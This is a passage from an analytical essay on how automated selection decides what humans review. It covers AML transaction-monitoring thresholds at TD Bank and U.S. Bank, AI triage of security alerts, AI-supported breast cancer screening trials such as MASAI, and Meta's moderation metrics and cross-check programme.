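The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also covers which transactions get reviewed. The bank must identify transactions outside the automated system and find another way to review them. It must also test its thresholds periodically and tell the board when they change. If that last rule had applied in 2011, the directors would at least have known that someone had switched off the cash scenarios, and could have asked a year later why they were still off.

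### Testing below the line

To check whether a threshold is too high, analysts can take a sample of transactions that fell just short of it and investigate them as if they had triggered an alert. Banks call this *below-the-line testing*. If many of the sampled transactions turn out to be suspicious, the bank should lower the threshold.

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest, fixed the number of alerts it would review instead of reviewing every alert above a set level of risk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* from the bank's 2018 settlement. Its main tool scored transactions by how unusual they were. Analysts reviewed 1,500 of the tool's alerts a month in 2004 but only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also capped the alerts from six of its 22 more specific rules. In late 2011 an employee reported that, for the four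 rules tested, 30% to 80% of the sampled items just below the cutoff for review had led to a suspicious activity report.

The bank did not have enough investigators to act on this, so it stopped the testing in April 2012. The employee who wrote the minutes gave a false reason, partly because he knew the OCC could ask to read them. A year later, new compliance officers drafted a presentation to warn the chief executive about the alert caps, but a senior executive who had overseen the programme for years deleted the references to the caps. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a later review of only part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports, on transactions worth over $700 million.

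TD Bank's compliance staff knew about the U.S. Bank case. In 2018, the officer who later failed to read the cash reports assured an oversight committee that TD Bank, unlike U.S. Bank, did test below each threshold. In fact, it had effectively stopped doing so, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

TD Bank would have learned a good deal about those scenarios from below-the-line testing, but very little about its largest gap. Suppose a bank's software scores customers from 0 to 100 and flags those above 80. Another 2,000 customers score between 70 and 80. Analysts investigate 100 of these, chosen at random, and find that 40 deserve a report. The bank can then estimate that about 800 of the 2,000 deserve one, give or take 200, so the threshold is clearly too high.

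The test doesn't cover customers who score below 70. A launderer who splits deposits into small amounts may score 15, and testers who look only just below the line will never see that account. U.S. Bank's testers sampled items less than 10% outside the threshold. TD Bank's domestic ACH payments had no score, so this kind of test could not have included them. The bank could have tested all 40 scenarios every month without discovering that its software skipped 92% of transactions.

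To find a gap like that, someone has to compare a list of everything the bank processes with a list of everything the software reads. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, treats risk coverage and data checks as separate steps from setting thresholds. Reviewing a random sample of all transactions, like the random audits some tax authorities run, could also reveal problems with coverage or thresholds, though most of the sample would be harmless.

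Below-the-line testing can also be used to reduce false alarms. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* recommends trying higher and lower thresholds partly for this reason. A bank that looks only at false alarms will find reasons to raise its thresholds, and FinCEN criticised TD Bank's early adjustments for roughly this.

### When AI closes the alerts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, usually complain of too many alerts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that overwhelmed analysts can often investigate only a limited number of them. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, where a vendor's system had raised alerts but the team was overwhelmed by irrelevant ones. Banks have the same problem. In June 2013, U.S. Bank's software flagged over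 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

Developers therefore want AI to close the harmless alerts before an analyst sees them. *CORTEX* mentions a system that learns from analysts' past actions and closes alerts by itself, and reports that such systems miss few real attacks. But that finding suffers from verification bias if the developers checked it only against the analysts' past decisions. Vendors also advertise AI agents that investigate every alert, but a buyer can't learn from that claim how many attacks the agents dismiss.

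Accuracy figures can leave open how many critical events a system misses. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), an AI system sorts security events into critical and non-critical with 82.8% accuracy, and wrongly marks 12% of the non-critical ones as critical. At those rates, it misses 22% of the critical events if half of all events are critical, and 64% if only one in ten is.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model in simulated two-day runs. The model received 114 alerts and decided which ones an analyst should see. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it read included part of an attack.

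The simulation knew about every attack, so it is possible to see where each one was lost:

| What happened | Attacks (of 73) |
|---|---|
| No alert ever raised | 34 |
| Alerts raised, but the AI closed them all | 12–17 |
| At least one alert reached the analysts | 22–27 |

The analysts would probably like this tool, because it raised the share of alerts that were real from 57% to more than 80%, by a rough calculation. But recall, the share of attacks detected, fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. These figures come from one simulation, and other models may do better.

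The AI could refer alerts it is unsure about to a human. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a system that must call in a human when its uncertainty is high, and that otherwise escalates only alerts it is confident about. The rest go into an archive for "optional human review". This should help with borderline cases, but a model that is confidently wrong will archive an attack without asking anyone, and busy analysts are unlikely to review much of the archive if they don't have to. A team could require analysts to review a random sample, say fifty archived alerts a week, to estimate how often the model archives a real attack. That estimate would not include attacks that never triggered an alert, like the 34 in the simulation.

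## Breast cancer screening, where AI decides how many radiologists look

Banks and security teams use selection because nobody could read everything. European breast screening programmes had the opposite habit of reading everything twice. Two radiologists look at each mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately. If either finds it suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains, and the woman may then get a callback for further tests. (Radiologists call this a "recall", and use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers found.)

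Having two radiologists read each mammogram catches cancers that one would miss, but it finds only about five cancers per 1,000 women in Sweden, so both radiologists spend nearly all their time on healthy breasts. Many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI, tested whether AI could decide which images need a second reader. It is the best test so far of AI selection before human review, because the researchers assigned women at random and then waited about two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

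### One reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for assigning radiologists. A program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

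Every image therefore still had at least one human reader, but low-scoring images had only one. If that radiologist overlooked a tumour in an image that scored 4, nobody else would look at it.

The radiologists could see the score in their worklist and next to the image. On examinations that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished reading and switched them on.

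Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Before each session, the sixteen participating radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so that the AI group would not systematically get the better readers. The radiologists knew which group's images they were reading.

### More cancers from fewer readings

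The last column compares the rates in the two groups, with the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) in brackets. The data on interval cancers, which appeared after a clear screening result, come from the trial's final analysis, and the counts were calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported | Double reading | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
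| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Callbacks | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Callbacks that were false alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

With AI support, the radiologists found 76 more cancers and raised seven more false alarms, in 48,444 fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

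Finding more cancers can lead to unnecessary and harmful treatment, because some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests useful early detection. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the least aggressive of the cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade (100 against 67), so some of the additional cancers may have been harmless.

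### Cancers that surface between screenings

Up to this point the trial was open to verification bias, because doctors had done biopsies only on women whom the radiologists called back.

Interval cancers help to fill this gap. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, define them as breast cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Typically, a woman with a clear result notices a lump a few months later and sees a doctor, and the diagnosis enters a cancer registry. Neither the AI program nor the radiologist who cleared her decides whether the cancer is diagnosed or recorded. TD Bank had no such outcome to count, because a money launderer whom the software misses has no reason to come forward later.

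Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (95% confidence interval 1.23–1.92) and 1.76 with double reading (1.42–2.15). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the difference at 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support (range 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more).

The researchers set out to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The data are compatible with an increase of up to 18%, so the trial narrowly met this target. Chance could easily explain the 12% reduction that Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports, so the safer conclusion is that removing most second readings did not do much harm.

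The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, calculated as the share of known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found. There were 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest are presumably cancers in the control group that double reading missed and that had not yet caused symptoms, including some that never would. If the control group also had 420 cancers, double reading found only 62% of them.

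Interval cancers include only the misses that grow fast enough to be noticed between screenings, and counting the slower ones requires longer follow-up. A British study of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening. Of the cancers found in that time, the first radiologist to read each image had caught 43.7%, and the AI 54.1%.

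An interval cancer isn't necessarily anyone's mistake. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* reviewed the earlier mammograms of 148 women with interval cancers. Reading errors accounted for 17% of the cancers, 24% were invisible on the image, and 6% were new since the screening. Most of the others had shown only minimal signs. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) classified 37 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme as potentially missed by radiologists. No selector could have brought the interval cancer rate to zero. The comparison in MASAI is still valid because both groups should have had about the same number of unavoidable cases.

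### Rare targets and a visible score

The marks on the images probably explain part of the improvement, since they can draw attention to a spot the radiologist overlooked. Sorting the images by risk may have helped too. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

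Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during ordinary screening than in that session.

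The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt with seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one improved detection of rare targets, namely bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms. (Airports use a related idea when they plant images of weapons in the baggage stream.)

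A risk score can single out a group of examinations in which cancer is common. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. If that share also held in MASAI, about one in 13 of the 3,800 top-scoring examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 157 overall. The rate among the remaining examinations would have been one in 1,100, so a radiologist reading only those should miss a larger share of the few cancers there, by the same prevalence effect.

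Hernström and colleagues intended this. They call it a "beneficial bias" because the score should make readers more suspicious where cancer is likely and less inclined to raise false alarms where it is not. But the trial combined the scores, the marks and the new reading rule, so it can't show how much attention contributed. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, researchers fitted AI into the process differently and detection rose by only 4–5%, though different software might also explain the smaller rise.

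Radiologists mostly didn't anchor on the program's highest scores, though anchoring is a danger whenever they are given a score. The program flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists called back only 38.9% of those women, even though their instructions were to call back all but the obvious false alarms.

There is less evidence about low scores. A radiologist who sees a 2 may look less carefully, and no one knows how often this led to a missed tumour. If it had happened often, the AI group should have had noticeably more interval cancers. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, still deserve watching because screening found fewer of them in the AI group (31 against 40). These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention a retrospective study that did not support the idea that AI underrates these cancers.

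### When no radiologist reads the normal images

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the same version of Transpara on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Under the trial's AI strategy, an examination that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every examination also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could check what the AI strategy would have left out.

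Compared with double reading, the AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 228 cancers rather than 198, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6–24.4%). It also raised the share of women called back from 4.8% to 5.5%, about 220 more women, which was too large an increase to meet the trial's standard.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI would have cleared 19,917 examinations on its own, including 11 (about one in 1,800) in which double reading found cancer. Among the examinations that radiologists would still have read, one in 47 had a known cancer.

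*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares those 11 missed cancers in the trial with 54 that only the AI strategy found. This makes the AI strategy look better than it was, because it missed 24 cancers that double reading found, 11 in the unread images and 13 in images that radiologists read. Finding 54 and missing 24 is still a good result. But the 54 came from AI-supported reading of the riskier images, and a programme could have that benefit without leaving any images unread.

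Leaving the low-risk mammograms unread saved 39,834 readings but missed 11 known cancers. In ordinary double reading, ten of those 11 had each been spotted by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader, as in MASAI, would therefore have found about six of them, but this would have taken roughly 20,000 readings. Some programmes will think that a poor use of scarce radiologists, while others may find it hard to tell a woman that no person looked at her images.

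Eleven is also a minimum, since it leaves out any cancers that the double readers missed too. Interval cancers in Córdoba can't show how many cancers the AI alone would have missed, because a woman was diagnosed if either strategy found a cancer, so tumours that the AI missed but the double readers found could not appear later. A retrospective Norwegian study, reported in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), estimated that AI triage could reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That percentage also leaves out cancers that the radiologists had missed.

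Regulators treat each product separately. In March 2026 ScreenPoint Medical said that neither the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance nor the European CE certificate covered autonomous use of Transpara. In September a competitor, Vara, received CE certification for autonomous reports on normal screening examinations in 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Certification permits this use but doesn't require screening programmes to adopt it, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, concludes that nobody had yet produced the evidence to support replacing the radiologist. The Córdoba trial has since supplied some of that evidence,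 but it doesn't include data on interval cancers.

### After the trial

A selector that worked in 2022 may work differently later. The Norwegian comparison found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share hardly changed (45.0% with the old version, 44.5% with the new one). A programme that tested the update only on cancers it had already found would have seen the improvement but not the lack of progress on interval cancers.

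The images can also change. When Google's AI ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to recalibrate the AI's threshold. They recommend continuous monitoring.

Interval cancers are a slow and noisy way to do that monitoring. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a programme that screens 20,000 women would have about 35 of them, and any count from 24 to 47 would be within normal variation. Managers would wait two years for the figure and could then easily mistake a 25% increase for chance. Having a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring images would be faster, but at Córdoba's rate it would find only one additional cancer per 1,800 images.

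MASAI also took place in one country, with one AI program, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists who called back few women. The ten-year review found that the performance of mammography AI on its own varied widely. The average score was 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96. The review therefore recommends local testing before use. Studies elsewhere are encouraging but less rigorous. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two, neither randomized, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%.

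Some programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they lack staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is starting a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial will include more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it could measure the effect on interval cancers much more precisely, provided the researchers follow the women for long enough.

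## Content moderation queues at Meta

The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening missed because the patients later noticed symptoms and saw a doctor. Posts that moderation misses on Facebook leave no such record, so Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to check posts that nobody has flagged to measure how much it misses. Meta does this and publishes the result next to a more flattering figure that people easily mistake for it.

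### How a post reaches a reviewer

Facebook's moderators originally worked from users' complaints. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes a later system in which classifiers, AI models that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, scan posts whether or not anyone has complained. When a classifier rates a violation as nearly certain, the system may remove the post without human review. Less certain cases join users' reports in a queue, which software ranks by how harmful a post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Software also routes each post to reviewers who know the language and the subject, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

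Suppose a user reports an insult that twelve people have seen. The same morning, a classifier estimates a 60% chance that a video incites violence, and people are sharing the video a thousand times an hour. The video goes to the front of the queue, and the insult may never reach the front because worse posts keep arriving. King and Gotimer acknowledged that reviewers would become less likely to look at low-severity reports about posts that few people see. Meta explains that software can also settle a report by itself, either by acting on the post or by leaving it alone.

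Meta has a good case for ranking. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, points out that users report fans of rival sports teams and spoilers for television shows, while people in areas with low digital literacy may not know they can report anything. Some posts also reach a large audience before anyone reports them. Meta says that reviewers under the old system often spent too much time on trivial or plainly allowed posts.

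If the classifiers give a harmful post a low score and nobody reports it, perhaps because it circulates in a group whose members like it, the post never enters the queue and no reviewer can correct the score. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so they learn mostly from posts that a user or a classifier already suspected, a problem known as selective labels.

### Fewer people, more AI

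In January 2025 Meta stopped scanning for less serious violations and began acting on them only after a user reported them. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In the first quarter of that year it acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. That number doesn't show whether there was less hate speech, because Meta had changed both what counted and how actively it searched. Meta also reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States, which was the purpose of the change.

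Since then Meta has started to replace older classifiers and some human review with large language models. It announced the plan in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and expects the transition to take several years. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the new system has consistently beaten the existing one in tests. People will still write the rules, evaluate the models and make some decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal against a disabled account. Meta will also cut back on the outside firms that supply moderators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

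One of the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Like TD Bank's comparison of its old and new software, these tests show a good deal about what the old selector missed, but not how much the new one misses.

### How 95% and 4% can both be true

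For years, Meta's best-known statistic on hate speech was its *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts that the company had found before any user reported them. Kantor gives 23.6% for the end of 2017 and about 95% for late 2020. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) puts the rate above 97% by October 2021.

Employees' estimates of how much hate speech Facebook removed were far lower. A senior engineer estimated 2% in mid-2019, and another team estimated 3–5% in March 2021. The figures come from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, but accounts differ on what they measure. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints the start of a Wall Street Journal article, describes them as the share of hate speech *views* that came from posts the automated systems removed. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC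 complaint* quotes documents in which employees wrote that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform and deleted less than 5% of the hate speech users posted. Both versions are compatible with a proactive rate of 95%.

Suppose that users publish 10,000 hateful posts in a month. The AI finds 380 of them before anyone complains, and reviewers remove another 20 after a complaint. Meta has removed 400 posts and found 95% of those by itself, but 9,600 are still up. The other two rows show what happens if the AI stays the same and reviewers treat complaints differently:

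| | Found by AI first | Removed after a complaint | Proactive rate | Share of hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 380 | 20 | 95% | 4% |
| Reviewers neglect complaints | 380 | 5 | 99% | 3.85% |
| Reviewers act on many more complaints | 380 | 380 | 50% | 7.6% |

A company can thus raise its proactive rate by ignoring its users' complaints. If it acted on them and removed nearly twice as many hateful posts, the rate would fall by almost half. Facebook seems to have raised its rate in a similar way. In about 2019, according to Fox Business, it cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the AI look more successful in the public statistics.

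People outside the company also confused the two percentages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified to Congress in 2020 that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. The figure is so close to the proactive rate at the time that it was probably the same statistic, which instead measures the share of removed hate speech that the company found itself.

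Rosen, then Meta's vice president of integrity, replied that critics had misread the proactive rate, and agreed that it does not measure what the company misses. He also objected to judging Facebook by removals alone. When a classifier suspects hate speech but isn't sure, Facebook may leave the post up and show it to fewer people. Lowering the bar for removal would also delete more posts by people who describe or condemn the abuse they have suffered. This is a fair defence of a low removal rate. Rosen asked readers to judge the company by a third number.

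### Sampling what people saw

Meta calculates *prevalence* as the share of views that go to posts that break its rules (Facebook, 2019). The company takes a sample of views, and people label the posts in it that break the rules. A post with a million views is therefore a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view.

Classifier scores and user reports do not affect a post's chance of selection. A hateful post that the classifiers missed and nobody reported is as likely to be selected as a harmless post with the same number of views. The estimate therefore covers posts that never entered the moderation queue, including those the ranking would have put last.

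Kantor reports that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.10–0.11% in the third quarter of 2020, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Rosen reports that it had fallen to about 0.05% a year later. These figures are consistent with the leaked estimates, since hate speech can be a small share of all views even if Facebook removes very little of it. Rosen attributes a significant part of the fall to improved AI. If Facebook removed as little hate speech as the employees thought, most of that part presumably came from showing suspect posts to fewer people.

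By measuring prevalence, Meta also found a side effect of its 2025 changes that it could not have found by counting removals. The company reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that violent and graphic content had become more prevalent on Facebook because of its efforts to reduce mistakes.

A small percentage can still be a lot of hate speech. If people saw 100 billion posts in a day, 0.05% would be 50 million views. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* mentions researchers' criticism that prevalence can mask the true amount. A worldwide average can also look good while moderation in one language fails. In the documents CBS News quotes, employees called the rate of action on hate speech in Afghanistan "worryingly low" and wrote that much anti-Muslim content in India went unflagged because Facebook lacked classifiers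 for Hindi and Bengali.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers label the sample. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples, so the actual prevalence may have changed little.

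Labelling enough views to measure prevalence is expensive when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about five violations, though anything from one to ten would be normal. Meta would need to label about 770,000 views to get within 10% of the true figure. Understandably, the company announced in March 2026 that AI would help measure prevalence, starting with the next reports.

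Using AI to label the sample could make the prevalence estimate much less useful. If the model that labels the sample misses the same kinds of hate speech as the model that scans the posts, they will be missing from both the queue and the prevalence figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but if AI also helped to label the samples, a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from the labelling. Meta could settle the question by having people label part of the same sample without seeing the AI's labels.

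Since late 2025 Meta has also published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Outsiders still can't work out what share of violating posts Meta removes, because Meta counts posts for precision and removals but views for prevalence.

### The accounts that took another route

For most users, Meta removes a post soon after a classifier or a reviewer decides that it breaks a rule. Under a programme called *cross-check*, however, Meta keeps lists of politicians, media organisations, celebrities, advertisers and others whose posts get extra human review before any removal.

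The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes the procedure in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (December 2022). A flagged post from a listed account stays up while a regional team reviews it. If that team also finds a violation, the post goes to a more specialised team, which may apply exceptions such as newsworthiness, and sometimes on to senior executives. A post can go through up to five reviews. If any reviewer after the first finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up for good.

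A cross-check reviewer can only cancel a flag or pass it on, so adding reviewers lets more violating posts stay up. A second radiologist has the opposite effect, because they can catch something the first one missed. If three further reviewers each wrongly clear 10% of the violating posts they see, independently of one another, about 27% of those posts will stay up.

The delay did harm even when the reviewers were right. A decision took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 222 days in the slowest case. Meta told the Board that people mostly see posts while they are fresh. The Board cites press reports that a football star's post with intimate images of another person, shared without consent, had 56 million views before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay.

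Meta says it runs the programme because it tries to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day, some of them affecting journalists in war zones or people posting about breast cancer. The Board accepted that Meta needed some way to catch such mistakes. Depending on the period, reviewers found that 30% to 90% of the flagged posts from listed accounts broke no rule, which is a strong argument for a second review.

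In 2021 Meta began to introduce another form of cross-check, its system for giving some moderation decisions an extra review. In this form, software picks out likely mistakes involving any account, not just those on Meta's list. Reviewers reversed 70–80% of the decisions they checked. But the regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts first, and a post that waited two to four days without a review dropped out of the queue and received the original penalty. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was probably removing many posts that its rules allowed. The error rate among the unreviewed posts may have been lower than 70%, because the software ranked the most likely mistakes first, but the reviewed posts aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

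### What the Oversight Board had not been told

The Oversight Board first heard of cross-check in 2021, while reviewing Meta's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Meta had left the programme out of the material it sent, and described it only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had been treated differently. In May 2021 the Board recommended that Meta explain cross-check publicly and report how its error rate compared with that of ordinary moderation.

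That September the Wall Street Journal published details from Haugen's documents. Some employees had called the special treatment "not publicly defensible". According to an internal report quoted by CBS News, reviewers looked at less than 10% of cross-checked content in 2020, so much of it did not get the promised extra review. The Board then concluded that Meta had not been fully forthcoming, and Meta asked it for a formal opinion on the programme.

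The Board asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. It also declined to provide the list of protected accounts, citing users' privacy. After almost five months it supplied a version without names, which gave little more than each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". Most of this information was missing for a quarter of the Instagram accounts. The Board could not check, for instance, whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they criticised.

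In Meta's cross-check programme, an account's priority depended partly on how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistaken removal. The Oversight Board found that the programme seemed designed more for business interests than for human rights, although Meta had emphasised human rights. It also found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta relied on the share of decisions that later reviewers reversed, which does not show which decision was right.

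The Board made 32 recommendations. Among other things, it wanted Meta to hide serious violations during the extra review, separate business partners from people whose speech matters for human rights, publish the criteria for its lists, and publicly mark some of the protected accounts. *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), which Meta kept updating, reports that by March 2023 the company had agreed to 11 in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and had rejected five. Meta agreed to separate the two groups of accounts where possible, use more reviewers who speak the language of the post, and brief the Board twice a year. It refused to let users apply for protection or to disclose who has it, fearing that people would target or manipulate the programme. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the list, though a weaker reason not to show it to the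 Board in confidence.

### What other outsiders can see

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations, and the Board depends on Meta for most of its information. In May–June 2022, about a third of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board.

Meta also hired the auditing firm EY to examine its public statistics. The assessment mainly covered the company's controls over how it collects, moves and adds up the data on prevalence and removals (Meta, 2022). An audit like this can confirm that Meta calculated its proactive rate correctly, but the rate still doesn't measure what Meta missed.

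European regulators have more power. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must normally give the user its reasons and send a copy to a public database. Like the proactive rate, the database covers only posts that platforms acted on. Platforms must also report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but the Act allows several ways to calculate these figures. A platform could count either posts or views, or it could count a violation as missed only if a user later reported it.

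The European Commission can demand internal data and explanations of how a platform's algorithms work. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard for users to report illegal content. If so, this would also have inflated the proactive rate by reducing user reports. Meta denied breaking the law.

The Act lets researchers request access to public data, such as posts and the reactions to them. Since 29 October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also apply for internal data to study risks to society, and the Commission's detailed rules mention data on content moderation as an example. An application can take months, and a platform may ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

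In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for giving researchers access to public data were burdensome and likely to leave them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing such access. Meta reports in its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that it has continued to expand access to the Meta Content Library, its searchable collection of public posts.

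Some outsiders have made their own prevalence estimates. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) covers misinformation on six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its results were consistent with those of an earlier round, which suggests lasting differences between the platforms. In the earlier round, the researchers had to find posts by keyword search, so they could not find false claims phrased in words they had not thought of.

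Meta can avoid that problem because it has a record of everything its users saw and can sample it at random. A vetted researcher could ask for such a sample, without Meta's labels, and have independent reviewers judge it. Privacy would limit what Meta could share, since many of the posts are visible only to friends or group members. But even a sample of only public posts would let outsiders check part of Meta's prevalence figure.

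## Legal document review and the estimate of what was missed

Outsiders who want to check Meta's figures still depend largely on what the company will share. During the *discovery* stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and ask a judge to enforce the demand. A large company may have millions of emails, so software picks out the ones worth reading, and the company's lawyers hand over those they consider relevant.

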